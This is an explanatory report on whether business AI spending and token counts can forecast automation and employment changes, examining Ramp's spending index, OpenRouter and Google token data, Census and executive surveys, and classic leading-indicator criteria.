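# Business AI Spending and Token Volume as Leading Indicators of Automation

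## What do AI spending and token counts measure, and what makes a leading indicator?

Business spending on artificial intelligence (AI) and the volume of text that AI models process both track how much companies use the technology. Most commercial use goes through large language models, programs that read text and generate text or computer code in reply. A few developers sell access to the strongest models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each sale is recorded as revenue for the developer, a payment on the buyer's company card, and a count of the text processed. Some observers treat these records as early evidence of automation. They reason that a firm automating work starts paying for AI before it stops paying the person who did the work, so a rise in AI spending could forecast a fall in payroll.

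Many of the figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI and Anthropic publish data on their own customers. Ramp, a payments company, publishes an index of business AI spending and sells tools for managing that spending.

### Paying for a support assistant

An online retailer that wants software to answer customers' questions about orders and returns could buy a finished product such as Fin, an AI assistant that companies attach to their existing helpdesk software. The vendor's price page, *Get the #1 AI Agent*, lists a charge of $0.99 per "outcome". An outcome usually means that the customer requested no further help after Fin's last answer, which would include a customer who gave up. Some conversations that Fin passes to an employee also count, if the retailer has set up a procedure that ends that way. The vendor's own helpdesk costs from $29 a month for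 each employee's seat, and a second assistant that helps staff find answers costs a further $35 per user.

The retailer's own engineers could instead build an assistant on a developer's model. Their software would call the model through an API (application programming interface), and the developer would normally bill by the token, the unit in which language models read and generate text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, though the count for the same text differs between models. Developers charge one rate for input tokens, which the customer sends to the model, and usually a higher rate for output tokens, which the model generates. Cached input, which the model reuses from an earlier request, can have a different price. Some models also generate reasoning tokens, intermediate text that does not appear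 in the answer, and OpenAI bills these as output.

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a month, and each takes 4,000 input tokens (the customer's messages and the relevant help pages) and 500 output tokens, for a monthly total of 45 million tokens. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses illustrative prices within the range that commercial providers charged in September 2026. Those tokens would cost $350 on its top tier, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, and $14 on its cheapest tier, at $0.20 and $1.20. If the retailer bought Fin instead and it settled 6,000 of the conversations, the retailer would buy no tokens itself and would pay $5,940, which also covers the vendor's software and profit.

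Subscriptions further weaken the link between use and payment. An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools over several steps. *Causely* (2026), a paper about a product for diagnosing software failures, notes that under a flat monthly fee per seat, an agent that uses 100,000 tokens per investigation adds no more to the buyer's bill than one that uses 10,000. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) notes that a firm paying by the token learns the cost of a call only once the model has finished, because the firm controls the length of what it sends but has little control over the length of the reply.

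Developers' headline revenue adds these channels together. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, groups subscriptions, business seats and API use as sales of access, separate from charges for a completed result, such as Fin's. Developers often report run-rate revenue, which scales the revenue of a recent short period up to a year. OpenAI's roughly $2 billion a month in March 2026 becomes about $24 billion a year. That total includes subscriptions that individuals buy for themselves, so it is a poor guide to business use unless consumer revenue is separated out.

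### Two identities

Two equations connect the money to the work:

Spending = effective price × tokens

Tokens = tasks × tokens per task

Both hold by definition. The effective price is what customers pay per million tokens, after discounts and after their choice between expensive and cheap models. For the retailer, it is $7.78 on the top tier and $0.31 on the cheapest. The same 45 million tokens would cost the retailer $132 per million if bought through Fin. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells API access to models from many developers, found that caching often brings a single model's effective price below its list price. For a subscriber, the effective price is the fee divided by the tokens, so it falls as employees use the assistant more.

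Tokens per task can vary as widely. A model that reasons at length before answering a question about a return uses more tokens than one that answers at once, even when the customer gets the same refund. Wording also matters. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* found that polite requests drew shorter replies. Outsiders rarely see tokens per task, and the nearest public proxy is tokens per request, which can be calculated from OpenRouter's token volume and request counts. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026. But an agent may send many requests to finish one job, so a request is often only part of a task.

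Substituting the second equation into the first gives spending as the product of effective price, tasks and tokens per task. Suppose a company's effective price halves over a year as token prices fall, while its tokens per task quadruple because it moves from a simple model to one that reasons. If it completes the same number of tasks, its AI bill doubles. A bill can also stay flat while the number of tasks rises sharply, if prices fall enough. Only the number of tasks bears directly on labor, and neither total spending nor total tokens isolates it.

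### From model capability to jobs

For AI to change employment, several things have to happen in order, and different records cover different steps. A model must become able to do some piece of work. Firms must then adopt it and use it with some intensity. Adoption is the share of firms that use AI at all, and intensity is how much each firm uses or spends. Together they make up diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. The use must result in completed tasks. Finally, the firm must respond by changing how many people it hires or how many hours its employees work.

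| Link | Records that observe it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Benchmark scores, meaning results on a fixed set of tasks | Whether any firm uses the model |
| Adoption | Company payments, surveys, counts of users | How much each firm uses |
| Intensity | Spending per employee, tokens per user | How many tasks lie behind the figure |
| Completed tasks | Classified samples of conversations, outcome billing | Whether a person would otherwise have done the work |
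| Hiring and hours | Payroll records, job advertisements, labor force surveys | Whether AI caused the change |

No usage series measures the last link. Payroll and survey data do, but they come from outside the AI industry, and a researcher has to combine them with usage data and rule out other causes.

Firms that all count as AI adopters can differ widely in how much they spend on it. In Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which draws on card and bill payments by more than 70,000 US businesses, the company said it was switching from measuring adoption to measuring spending per employee because the share of firms using AI was approaching 100%. The median firm spent $11.38 per employee per month, about the price of one seat on a chat subscription. The top 10% spent $611 and the top 1% spent $7,449. An adoption rate counts all these firms the same, so a forecast of job losses that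 did likewise would discard most of the information.

Token data show the same spread. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user. In June 2026 the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many as firms in the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI calls tokens "an imperfect measure of business value", since a short reply can be worth more than a long one, but defends them as a proxy for how much work employees hand to AI. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), reasoning models and Google's practice of running AI on every search query inflate token counts, while gains in model efficiency lower them. Business spending on APIs leaves out models that firms run themselves, and counts of monthly users miss business use almost entirely.

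Classified samples of AI use come closest to recording tasks. Anthropic (2026) uses its model Claude to classify anonymized conversations and API transcripts by occupational task, whether the work succeeded, and how people work with the model. Use counts as automation when a person delegates a whole task with little back-and-forth, and as augmentation when the person works on the task with the model by revising drafts, asking for feedback or learning. In November 2025, Anthropic classed 52% of conversations on its chat service as augmentation and 45% as automation. Automation dominated the API traffic, where software usually sends the requests.

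Automation use is a characteristic of a conversation with AI, while labor substitution occurs when a firm buys less human labor for given work because AI does that work. Automation use can occur without labor substitution, most plainly when nobody would have done the task otherwise. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* advises customers to track cost per outcome ahead of token consumption. One comparison it suggests is what the work would have cost without AI, and it allows that the customer might never have attempted the work.

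Even when AI takes over work that people used to do, a firm's total employment doesn't have to fall. Suppose 100 support employees spend half their hours on routine questions, and a bot takes over all of those questions. The firm can then lay off 50 people, or keep all 100 and use the freed hours for harder calls and sales.

Ikea chose something close to the second course. In 2021 it introduced a support chatbot named Billie. Ingka Group, Ikea's largest retailer, reported in *AI and Remote Selling bring IKEA design expertise to the many* (2023) that Billie had resolved about 47% of the enquiries it received up to 2023, some 3.2 million interactions, and saved nearly €13 million, or about €4 per interaction. Ingka retrained 8,500 call center workers to handle complex queries or sell interior design. Zillman (2026) reported in *Inside Ikea's big bet on humans in the age of AI* that the bot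 now assists 74% of the customers who use it, and that the hundreds of corporate layoffs at Ikea's two main companies in spring 2026 did not affect the sales centers where the retrained staff work.

This evidence is limited because the figures are Ikea's own and don't show how many people the centers would employ without Billie. Calls had reached up to three times their normal volume during the pandemic, so the bot may have let the company hire fewer people. The new sales work may also have grown less than it appears. Zillman says sales through the centers rose to €1.25 billion in the last fiscal year from €1.08 billion, but Ingka had already reported €1.3 billion for fiscal 2022. Either the company changed what it counts or part of the growth is a recovery from an earlier drop.

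Other firms with similar technology made or announced cuts. Uber cut 10% of its customer service operations as it embraced AI, CX Today reported. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 support roles because, it said, a bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but it withdrew the cuts within weeks, according to ITPro. The bank confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to think it no longer needed the roles. Token logs from these support bots would not show which of the three things each company had done with its staff.

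### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator is a series that regularly changes direction before the outcome of interest does, and so helps forecast it. Economists developed this meaning over decades of forecasting recessions. In 1938 Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns, at the National Bureau of Economic Research, studied nearly 500 economic series and picked the 21 most trustworthy signs of recovery, as Moore and Shiskin recount in *Introduction and Summary* (1967). OpenAI uses the phrase more loosely in *Enterprise signals*, to describe its research on how its own employees work with agents.

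*An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators* (Moore and Shiskin, 1967) gave 122 economic series a score out of 100 on each of six criteria: economic significance, statistical adequacy, conformity to past cycles, consistent timing, smoothness and prompt publication. The series included help-wanted advertisements and the average factory workweek, which employers can adjust before they hire or lay off workers.

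They intended their system for short-term forecasts of business cycles, not for studies of long-run growth. Automation may be a long trend with no cycles, in which case the event to forecast is a change of pace in hiring or hours for the affected work. With that adjustment, the rest of this report uses four tests, drawn from this tradition and from general forecasting practice, to assess AI spending, token volume and rival indicators.

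The first requirement of a leading indicator is a steady lead. Mitchell and Burns wanted it to turn ahead of the economy by an invariable interval of three months, or preferably six. A lead is easy to misjudge from a short record. Moore and Shiskin describe a series on unemployment among married men that led two business cycle peaks by 19 and 11 months, an average of 15. Related series with much longer histories suggested that the typical lead was closer to four months.

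The indicator also needs a stable relation to the outcome, so that a given rise implies about the same thing next year as it does now. Moore and Shiskin looked for an economic reason for the relation, which gives some assurance that it will last, and for a series that keeps measuring the same thing. Billing changes can alter what AI spending measures. Anthropic began moving business customers from per-seat to per-token billing in late 2025, which could triple costs for heavy users, according to *Causely*. A customer's spending could therefore jump even if its employees used AI exactly as they had the month before.

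A leading indicator must also give few false signals, and Anthropic's data contain a recent example of one. Between January and August 2025, the share of its chat conversations in which users delegated a task outright rose from 27% to 39%. If that trend had continued, the share would have reached about 44% by November, but it was 32%. Anthropic concluded that use was still trending toward automation, but more slowly than the August spike had implied. It suggested that new product features may have drawn users back toward collaboration.

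A leading indicator must also predict data that the forecaster did not use to fit the relation. Someone who searches through hundreds of series will find a few that match past turning points by luck. To guard against this, a researcher estimates the relation between, say, token volume and hiring up to some date, uses it to forecast the months after that date, and compares the errors with those of a simple forecast from past hiring alone. If the errors are no smaller, token volume did not improve the forecast, even if it had moved closely with hiring before. This check needs a long record. Mitchell and Burns hoped for half a century of data, but the weekly OpenRouter series that *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reconstructed from archived web pages uses captures that begin in November 2023.

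## Where do the figures come from, and whom do they cover?

A forecast based on AI records also depends on whose behavior they capture. Firms that pay with a Ramp card, programmers who buy through OpenRouter and executives who answer surveys are not cross-sections of employers. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks US businesses about AI every two weeks, comes closest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes it as nationally representative.

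Other surveys go to executives. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives at firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026*, a comparison by the AI investor Benaich (2026). The table compares these surveys with the records that AI developers, OpenRouter and Ramp publish.

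| Source | What it records | Whom it covers | How often | Publisher and interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' financial filings | Revenue and costs | All customers, usually including consumers | Quarterly, for listed companies | The developers, which want a high share price but face penalties for false statements |
| Developers' token announcements | Total tokens processed | Everyone who uses that developer's models | When the company chooses | The developers, which gain from an appearance of rapid growth |
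| Ramp AI Index | Payments to AI vendors | More than 85,000 US firms that use Ramp | Monthly, with some weekly data | Ramp, which sells tools for managing AI spending |
| OpenRouter | Tokens, by model | Programmers and firms that buy through the marketplace | Weekly totals | OpenRouter, which earns more as traffic grows |
| U.S. Census Bureau business survey | Whether a firm used AI in the last two weeks | A sample of 1.2 million US employers | Every two weeks | A government agency with no AI product to sell |
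| Executive surveys | Executives' accounts of their own firms | Firms that take part, often large ones | Yearly or irregularly | Central banks and universities, or consultancies that sell advice on AI |
| OpenAI's enterprise reports | Customers' use of OpenAI products | OpenAI's business customers | Irregularly | OpenAI, which sells those products |

Audited accounts are the hardest of these figures to inflate, but they count dollars and rarely show which industries the customers belong to or how many people those customers employ. Anthropic now has to publish such accounts because it recently listed on the stock market. Outside estimates of the whole market are checked less strictly. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the figure a year earlier. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so it profits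 if other investors believe in that growth.

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) describes adoption as accelerating and deepening. OpenAI published it on a web page with a button for contacting its sales team. OpenAI can measure its own customers' usage precisely, but a firm that moves its work to Anthropic looks the same in OpenAI's records as a firm that has cut back on AI.

Many firms are in a position to switch AI vendors. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), a newsletter by Ramp's lead economist, reports that 40.6% of Ramp's firms paid OpenAI in October 2026 and 44.8% paid Anthropic. Since 56.8% paid any AI vendor, at least 28.6% must have paid both. Among customers of Ramp's token management product, total token spending rose 8.9% between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, while OpenAI's share of it fell from 44.2% to 35.1%. Those firms' token spending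 at OpenAI therefore fell by about 14%. Ramp warns that this group does not represent its customers generally, and its monthly figures show business token spending at OpenAI rising 2.1% in October.

### How Ramp turns payments into an index

Ramp's software extracts merchant names and line items from its customers' receipts and invoices and flags payments for AI products. A firm counts as an adopter in any month with at least one such payment, so one employee's subscription is enough. Ramp calculates spending per employee by dividing a firm's flagged payments by its headcount.

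The latest edition, published on November 11, covers October 2026. That month, 56.8% of firms paid for AI, one percentage point more than in September. The median paying firm spent $16.32 per employee per month. According to Kharazian, the median was $801 among the top 10% and $10,200 among the top 1%. In September, AI made up 5.77% of Ramp customers' non-payroll spending, slightly less than in August.

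The $16.32 figure excludes firms that pay nothing for AI, so it overstates what the typical Ramp customer spends. In October, 43.2% of firms in the sample paid nothing, so the median firm in the whole sample ranked above only about an eighth of the firms that paid.

Ramp believes it underestimates adoption because it cannot observe free tools or employees who use personal accounts for work. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* adds that it probably misses firms that get Google's Gemini at no extra charge with Google Workspace. AI bought through a cloud contract is another likely gap. For example, a company that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service is charged for it as part of a much larger Amazon bill. Ramp does not explain in its published method how it treats such bills. Line items might reveal some of the AI spending, but a single total for cloud services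 would not.

Ramp's list of AI vendors is also short, based on a definition Ramp called "fairly narrow" when it relaunched the index in June 2026. It covers the main model developers, AI infrastructure companies and some highly specialized sellers. A firm whose accounting software gained AI features at the last upgrade would not count as an adopter for that alone. The retailer that paid Fin for each settled conversation would count only if Fin's vendor were on the list.

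These omissions push the index down, but Ramp's sample of firms pushes it up. In September, 50.0% of small businesses on Ramp paid for AI. The Census rate for the largest employers (250 people or more) averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to October 4, by the software developer Simon Willison's calculation (Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In retail, Ramp's rate was 49.9%, compared with about 14% in the Census data for May. Reweighting Ramp's sample to match the national mix of sizes and industries would leave most of that gap. Firms that choose Ramp for their company cards may be quicker to buy new software than other firms of the same size and industry.

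The set of firms also changes. It grew from more than 70,000 in June to more than 85,000 by the autumn, and new firms can move an average even if no existing customer changes its behavior. Ramp also appears to revise past months. Kharazian reported that the median rose $0.93 in October, which implies $15.39 for September, but Ramp had earlier published $15.70. The $0.31 difference is about a third of the monthly change, and a forecaster working at the time would have had only the first figure.

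Readers can easily mistake Ramp's sample for the whole country. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, apparently draws on Ramp's series and states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. The Census rate for September 21 to October 4 was 24.6%, as charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

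### Who buys through OpenRouter

OpenRouter carries about 2% of the world's tokens. If that share is right, its 164 trillion tokens a week in October 2026 imply a world total of roughly 8 quadrillion. Nobody publishes the true total, so both the share and the world total are rough.

OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, appeals most to programmers who want to compare models or switch to a cheaper one without opening an account with each developer. A large company that has settled on one model can negotiate a discount and buy directly from the developer, in which case its tokens don't pass through OpenRouter. Employees' ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions bypass it too. The *State of AI* study of OpenRouter's traffic found that people used it for programming but also, unexpectedly often, for creative role-play, which has little to do with paid work. OpenRouter's totals are therefore better evidence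 of how technically skilled buyers choose among models than of how much AI the average employer uses.

### From 18% to 78%

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve staff member, compares three survey estimates of US AI adoption for the last two months of 2025. The Census survey found that about 18% of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for their jobs. A survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that about 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

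Estimates of AI adoption in the same economy can differ widely and all be correct, because some count firms, some weight firms by employees, and some count workers who use AI. Suppose an economy has ten firms. One employs 910 people, 400 of whom use AI, and the other nine employ ten people each and do not use it. Then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of workers are employed by a firm that uses it, and 40% of workers use it themselves. US jobs are also concentrated in large firms. Those with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56.2% of jobs.

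Allen thinks the spread probably comes mainly from differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis. Census data suggest that weighting alone explains less than a quarter of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses a supplement to the Census survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when the same answers are weighted by employment. That difference is 14 points of a 60-point spread.

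The breadth of the question accounts for more of the gap. The Atlanta Fed asked about seven kinds of technology, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. When Allen counts only text generation with large language models, the 78% falls to 54%. That is still 22 points above the employment-weighted Census rate, even though the Census question is not limited to language models.

The remaining differences between surveys must come from who answers and how they understand the question. In late 2025, about 10% to 11% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Only about 20,000 of the 200,000 businesses contacted in each round replied, and they may differ from those that did not. Executives know more about company policy, but Allen points out that they may also feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents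 reported regular use of AI at their organizations, and 36% of respondents came from organizations with revenue above $1 billion. High adoption rates can also coexist with light use. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms in their four countries actively used AI, while the executives averaged 1.5 hours of use a week.

The largest change in the Census figure came from rewording the survey question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". In Census interviews quoted by Ramp, some respondents thought the question did not apply to them, and others answered no but then mentioned using AI for hiring or accounting. When the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, the measured rate nearly doubled. Ramp had argued for months that the old figure was too low, and it was right about the wording.

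The old series had also produced a false alarm in September 2025, when the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. Willison found that, under the new question, the rate for companies of the same size was around 30% by February 2026 and around 40% by October.

In the latest Census figures, 25.0% of US businesses use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) takes both figures from a tracker that Goldman Sachs published on December 1. Firms have lately underestimated their own AI use, and current adoption is 2.3 percentage points above what they predicted six months earlier. Adoption is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

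That 25.0% probably includes answers to yet another wording of the question. Since October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that the share of businesses unsure whether they use it has since reached 13.9%. Nobody has shown that the new name is the cause. If the 25.0% is a share of all answers, leaving out the unsure firms would raise it to about 29%.

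A rate that is always ten points too low does little harm to forecasts, because its changes are still informative. Changing the wording of the survey question does more harm, because the series has to start again. One Census economist opposed the 2025 revision for this reason, and the comparable record is now barely a year long.

### The top 1%

Kharazian says that 1% of businesses account for 80% of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's data excludes consumers and companies that don't pay through Ramp, so the figure is best read as a share of business revenue from firms like Ramp's customers. He describes the 1% as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, whose spending tends to move together.

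Suppose 1,000 firms pay the two developers a total of $1 million a month. Ten firms pay $80,000 each, and the other 990 pay about $202 each. The average is $1,000 per firm, which is far from what either group pays. If revenue then rises by 20%, the ten large buyers could have spent a quarter more while the other 990 spent the same, or the 990 could have doubled their spending while the ten spent the same. The developers' revenue would be identical in both cases, but the typical employer's spending would have changed only in the second.

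A small number of companies employ most American workers, so the concentration of AI spending would matter less for jobs if the biggest buyers were also the biggest employers. Ramp's description of the biggest buyers makes that unlikely, and spending per employee varies too much for company size to explain the concentration. The median paying firm spends about $196 per employee a year, while a firm in the top 1% spends about 625 times as much.

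Ranking firms by spending per employee gives a different list from ranking them by total spending. A startup with five employees could reach the top 1% by spending per employee with a bill of $51,000 a month. A bank that spends $100 on each of its 20,000 employees would rank far lower, although its $2 million bill makes it the more valuable customer. The two groups seem to overlap only partly in the October figures. Median spending in the top 1% by spending per employee rose 9%. If the firms that supply 80% of revenue had raised their spending by as much, that increase alone would have lifted the two developers' business revenue by about 7%. Instead, token spending grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic.

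A downturn in venture funding could cut these firms' AI budgets at the same time, and total AI spending would fall without any change in what AI can do. Rapid growth at the same firms could raise the total while restaurants and building contractors worked as before. In September, 33.0% of accommodation and food businesses on Ramp paid for any AI. Forecasters of national employment would want spending broken down by industry and weighted by number of workers. Users of Ramp's index can now filter by sector, business size and funding background, so they can exclude venture-backed firms, but they cannot add employers that have never used Ramp.

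## What does a rising token count mean?

Even a token count that covered every employer would not measure how much work was done, because the number of tokens needed to finish one task can vary many times over. Google publishes the best-known totals. Google (2025) announced in July that it was processing more than 980 trillion tokens a month across its products, twice the 480 trillion it had reported in May. By October the figure was over 1.3 quadrillion, according to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2025). In May 2026 it was over 3.2 quadrillion. In *I/O 2026*, Pichai (2026) called tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of AI adoption and said that many of them represented a problem being solved.

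The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that Google's token total mostly measures computing effort. It attributes the rise mainly to Google's switch to reasoning models, and cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. At that ratio, moving one request in 16 from the old model to the new one would double the total with no increase in requests. Google has not published how much of the growth came from this switch, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

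The doubt also applies to changes in the growth rate, which matter most to a forecaster. Google's token count doubled in the two months to July 2025, then grew by only a third over the next three months. That could mean adoption was slowing, or only that most of the switch to reasoning models was over.

Google's API traffic is a better guide to business demand. It rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 19 billion in May 2026 and nearly 32 billion by October 2026, according to Alphabet results reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Over a 30-day month, May's rate comes to about 820 trillion tokens, a quarter of Google's total for that month. Much of the rest presumably came from consumer products such as Google Search, whose AI summaries had 2.5 billion monthly users. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) gave investors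 the API rate but no monthly total.

### Why the same task can take more tokens

Reasoning is the simplest cause to illustrate. The retailer's support assistant used 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per conversation, or 45 million tokens a month. If the retailer switches to a model that also generates 3,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per conversation, its monthly volume rises to 75 million tokens, even though customers still have 10,000 conversations. The answers may be better, but the token count would rise by the same amount if they were not.

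Agents raise the count faster, because a language model keeps no memory between requests. The software running the agent normally has to send the instructions, the earlier steps and the results of each tool call again every time it asks for the next step. Suppose the instructions and the customer's message take 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000 more. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 3,000 at the second and 11,000 at the tenth. Over *n* steps it reads

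2,000*n* + 500*n*(*n* − 1)

tokens. Ten steps therefore take 65,000 input tokens, although the whole record of the job is only 12,000 tokens long. Twenty steps take 230,000, so a job with twice as many steps uses three and a half times as many tokens. Some agent software shortens or summarizes the record as it goes, which slows this growth.

Most of what an agent reads is therefore repetition. In the ten-step job, 54,000 of the 65,000 input tokens were already in the previous request. Developers usually charge less for repeated text that they have cached. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) defines the cache hit rate as the cached share of all input tokens, which could reach 83% in the example. A higher hit rate lowers the bill without changing the number of tokens, so an engineering team that fixes its caching can halve its spending in a month when its token volume is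 flat.

Failed attempts also add to the token count. If an agent succeeds half the time and starts again after each failure, it needs an average of two attempts per finished job. Raising its success rate to 80% cuts that to 1.25, which reduces the token count by more than a third. Some failures never lead to a finished job. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a software executive whose agent spent that amount over one weekend. At $5 per million tokens, the top-tier input price in the retailer example, $1,000 buys 200 million tokens, more than four months of the retailer's traffic.

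The way tokens are counted can also change. Each model has a tokenizer, a set of rules that splits text into tokens, and a developer may alter it in a new release. If the new rules split the same documents into 10% more tokens, customers who upgrade will appear to use the model 10% more.

### Code that runs without the model

Tokens per task can also fall sharply while automation continues, if a firm uses a model to write ordinary software that then does the job without calling the model again. Suppose 3,000 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly conversations are from customers asking where their parcel is. A programmer has a model write a tracking page, which takes perhaps a few hundred thousand tokens once. Customers then look up their own parcels, and the assistant's volume drops from 45 million tokens a month to 31.5 million. The retailer has automated as much as before, but a forecaster tracking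 its tokens would record a 30% decline.

Zapier, which sells software for connecting and automating business applications, has some data on how common this is. It ranked 1,500 larger customers by their use of AI in automated workflows. Among the 375 companies in the top quarter, AI performed only about 18% of the steps in an AI workflow, and rules and conventional code did most of the rest. The figures appear in *Zapier's Heaviest AI Users Spend $30,000 a Month* (2026), an article from the news site State of AI (not the OpenRouter study of the same name). The article notes that the conclusion suits Zapier's business. Zapier's chief executive, Wade Foster, also said that the company's own heaviest users spend up to $30,000 a month on agents that write and repair code in loops. Code written with AI can therefore take a great many tokens to produce but none to run.

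Token volume could be hard to use as a leading indicator if it peaks while firms are building their automated systems and falls once the systems work, which may be when the firms start to need fewer people.

### What grew on OpenRouter

Token totals from OpenRouter, the marketplace for models, are more detailed than Google's. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenRouter's records to separate agentic tokens from the rest. It counts a response's tokens as agentic if the model ends the response by calling an external tool, for instance to run code or query a database. The table compares September 2025 with the first 27 days of September 2026.

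| Tokens on OpenRouter | September 2025 | September 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 1.82 trillion | 371.10 trillion | 204-fold |
| All other | 19.60 trillion | 112.16 trillion | 5.7-fold |
| Total | 21.42 trillion | 483.26 trillion | 22.6-fold |

If the data covered all of September, each growth figure would be about a tenth higher. Agentic tokens account for 80% of the increase, and their share of the total rose from 8.5% to 76.8%. That share was flat from June 2025 until October, when it began to climb just after Anthropic released version 2.0 of Claude Code, its agent for programmers.

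The 23-fold rise is weak evidence about the average company, because OpenRouter gained customers during the year and Google's API volume grew less than fivefold in roughly the same period. The agentic series is also volatile. It fell 46% between May and June 2025, from 1.51 trillion tokens to 0.82 trillion. That fall did not signal a retreat from agents, since the steepest growth on record came right after it.

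OpenRouter also classifies about one request in a thousand by the type of task. In the sample from June to October 2026, the average agent request, such as executing a workflow or planning several steps, used 48,282 tokens, and the average coding request used 61,007. Requests to extract or transform data averaged 6,783 tokens, and all other requests averaged 9,477. Agent and coding tasks made up 24.5% of the requests but 66.5% of the tokens.

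A change in the mix of requests can therefore look like growth in use. For example, 1,000 requests with no agent or coding tasks use about 8.8 million tokens, based on the average of about 8,800 tokens for the other types. If 245 of them become agent and coding requests, matching the mix in the OpenRouter sample, the total more than doubles to 19.8 million. The number of finished jobs may even fall, since an agent often needs many requests to finish one.

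Token volume also gives the most weight to long tasks. Translation requests averaged 2,029 tokens, while requests to build part of a user interface averaged 77,974. A hobbyist building a website with a model could easily produce more tokens than a company that replaced its translators with one. Role play and fiction took 4.0% of the sampled tokens and customer support took 1.3%, even though support requests used more tokens on average.

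### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026 some companies began to treat high token use as a sign of a good employee, and using as many tokens as possible became known as "tokenmaxxing". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process those tokens, said something was wrong if an engineer who was paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*.

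Munis (2026) reported that a Meta employee built an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which tracked more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, so a contest inside one company involved about 78% as many tokens as all of OpenRouter's customers used in March 2026 (76.9 trillion). Economists use OpenRouter's data to study the whole market.

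The Decoder reported that some Meta employees left agents running for hours to raise their token counts. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software developers, describes people at the top of the leaderboard producing throwaway work, and outages that looked like the result of careless AI-written code. The newsletter estimates that the 60.2 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's API prices, but assumes Meta paid much less. That is $15 per million tokens, which is probably too high for agents that mostly reread cached text. Meta abolished the leaderboard in April after press reports.

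Employees can feel pressure to use more tokens even without formal rewards. Amazon told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several said they thought managers were watching it anyway, according to Fortune (2026).

Before a company ranks its staff by tokens, an employee's count is mostly a by-product of the work. People who give a model more to do usually use more tokens, so the count is a rough guide to how much work the model is doing. A ranking gives employees a reason to raise the count for its own sake. They can find more useful work for the model or leave an agent running overnight, which is much easier. As more people leave agents running, the ranking increasingly identifies those who waste the most tokens, and the company's total stops tracking the work done. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who made the point about targets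 for the money supply. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, compared tokenmaxxing to the old habit of judging programmers by how many lines of code they wrote.

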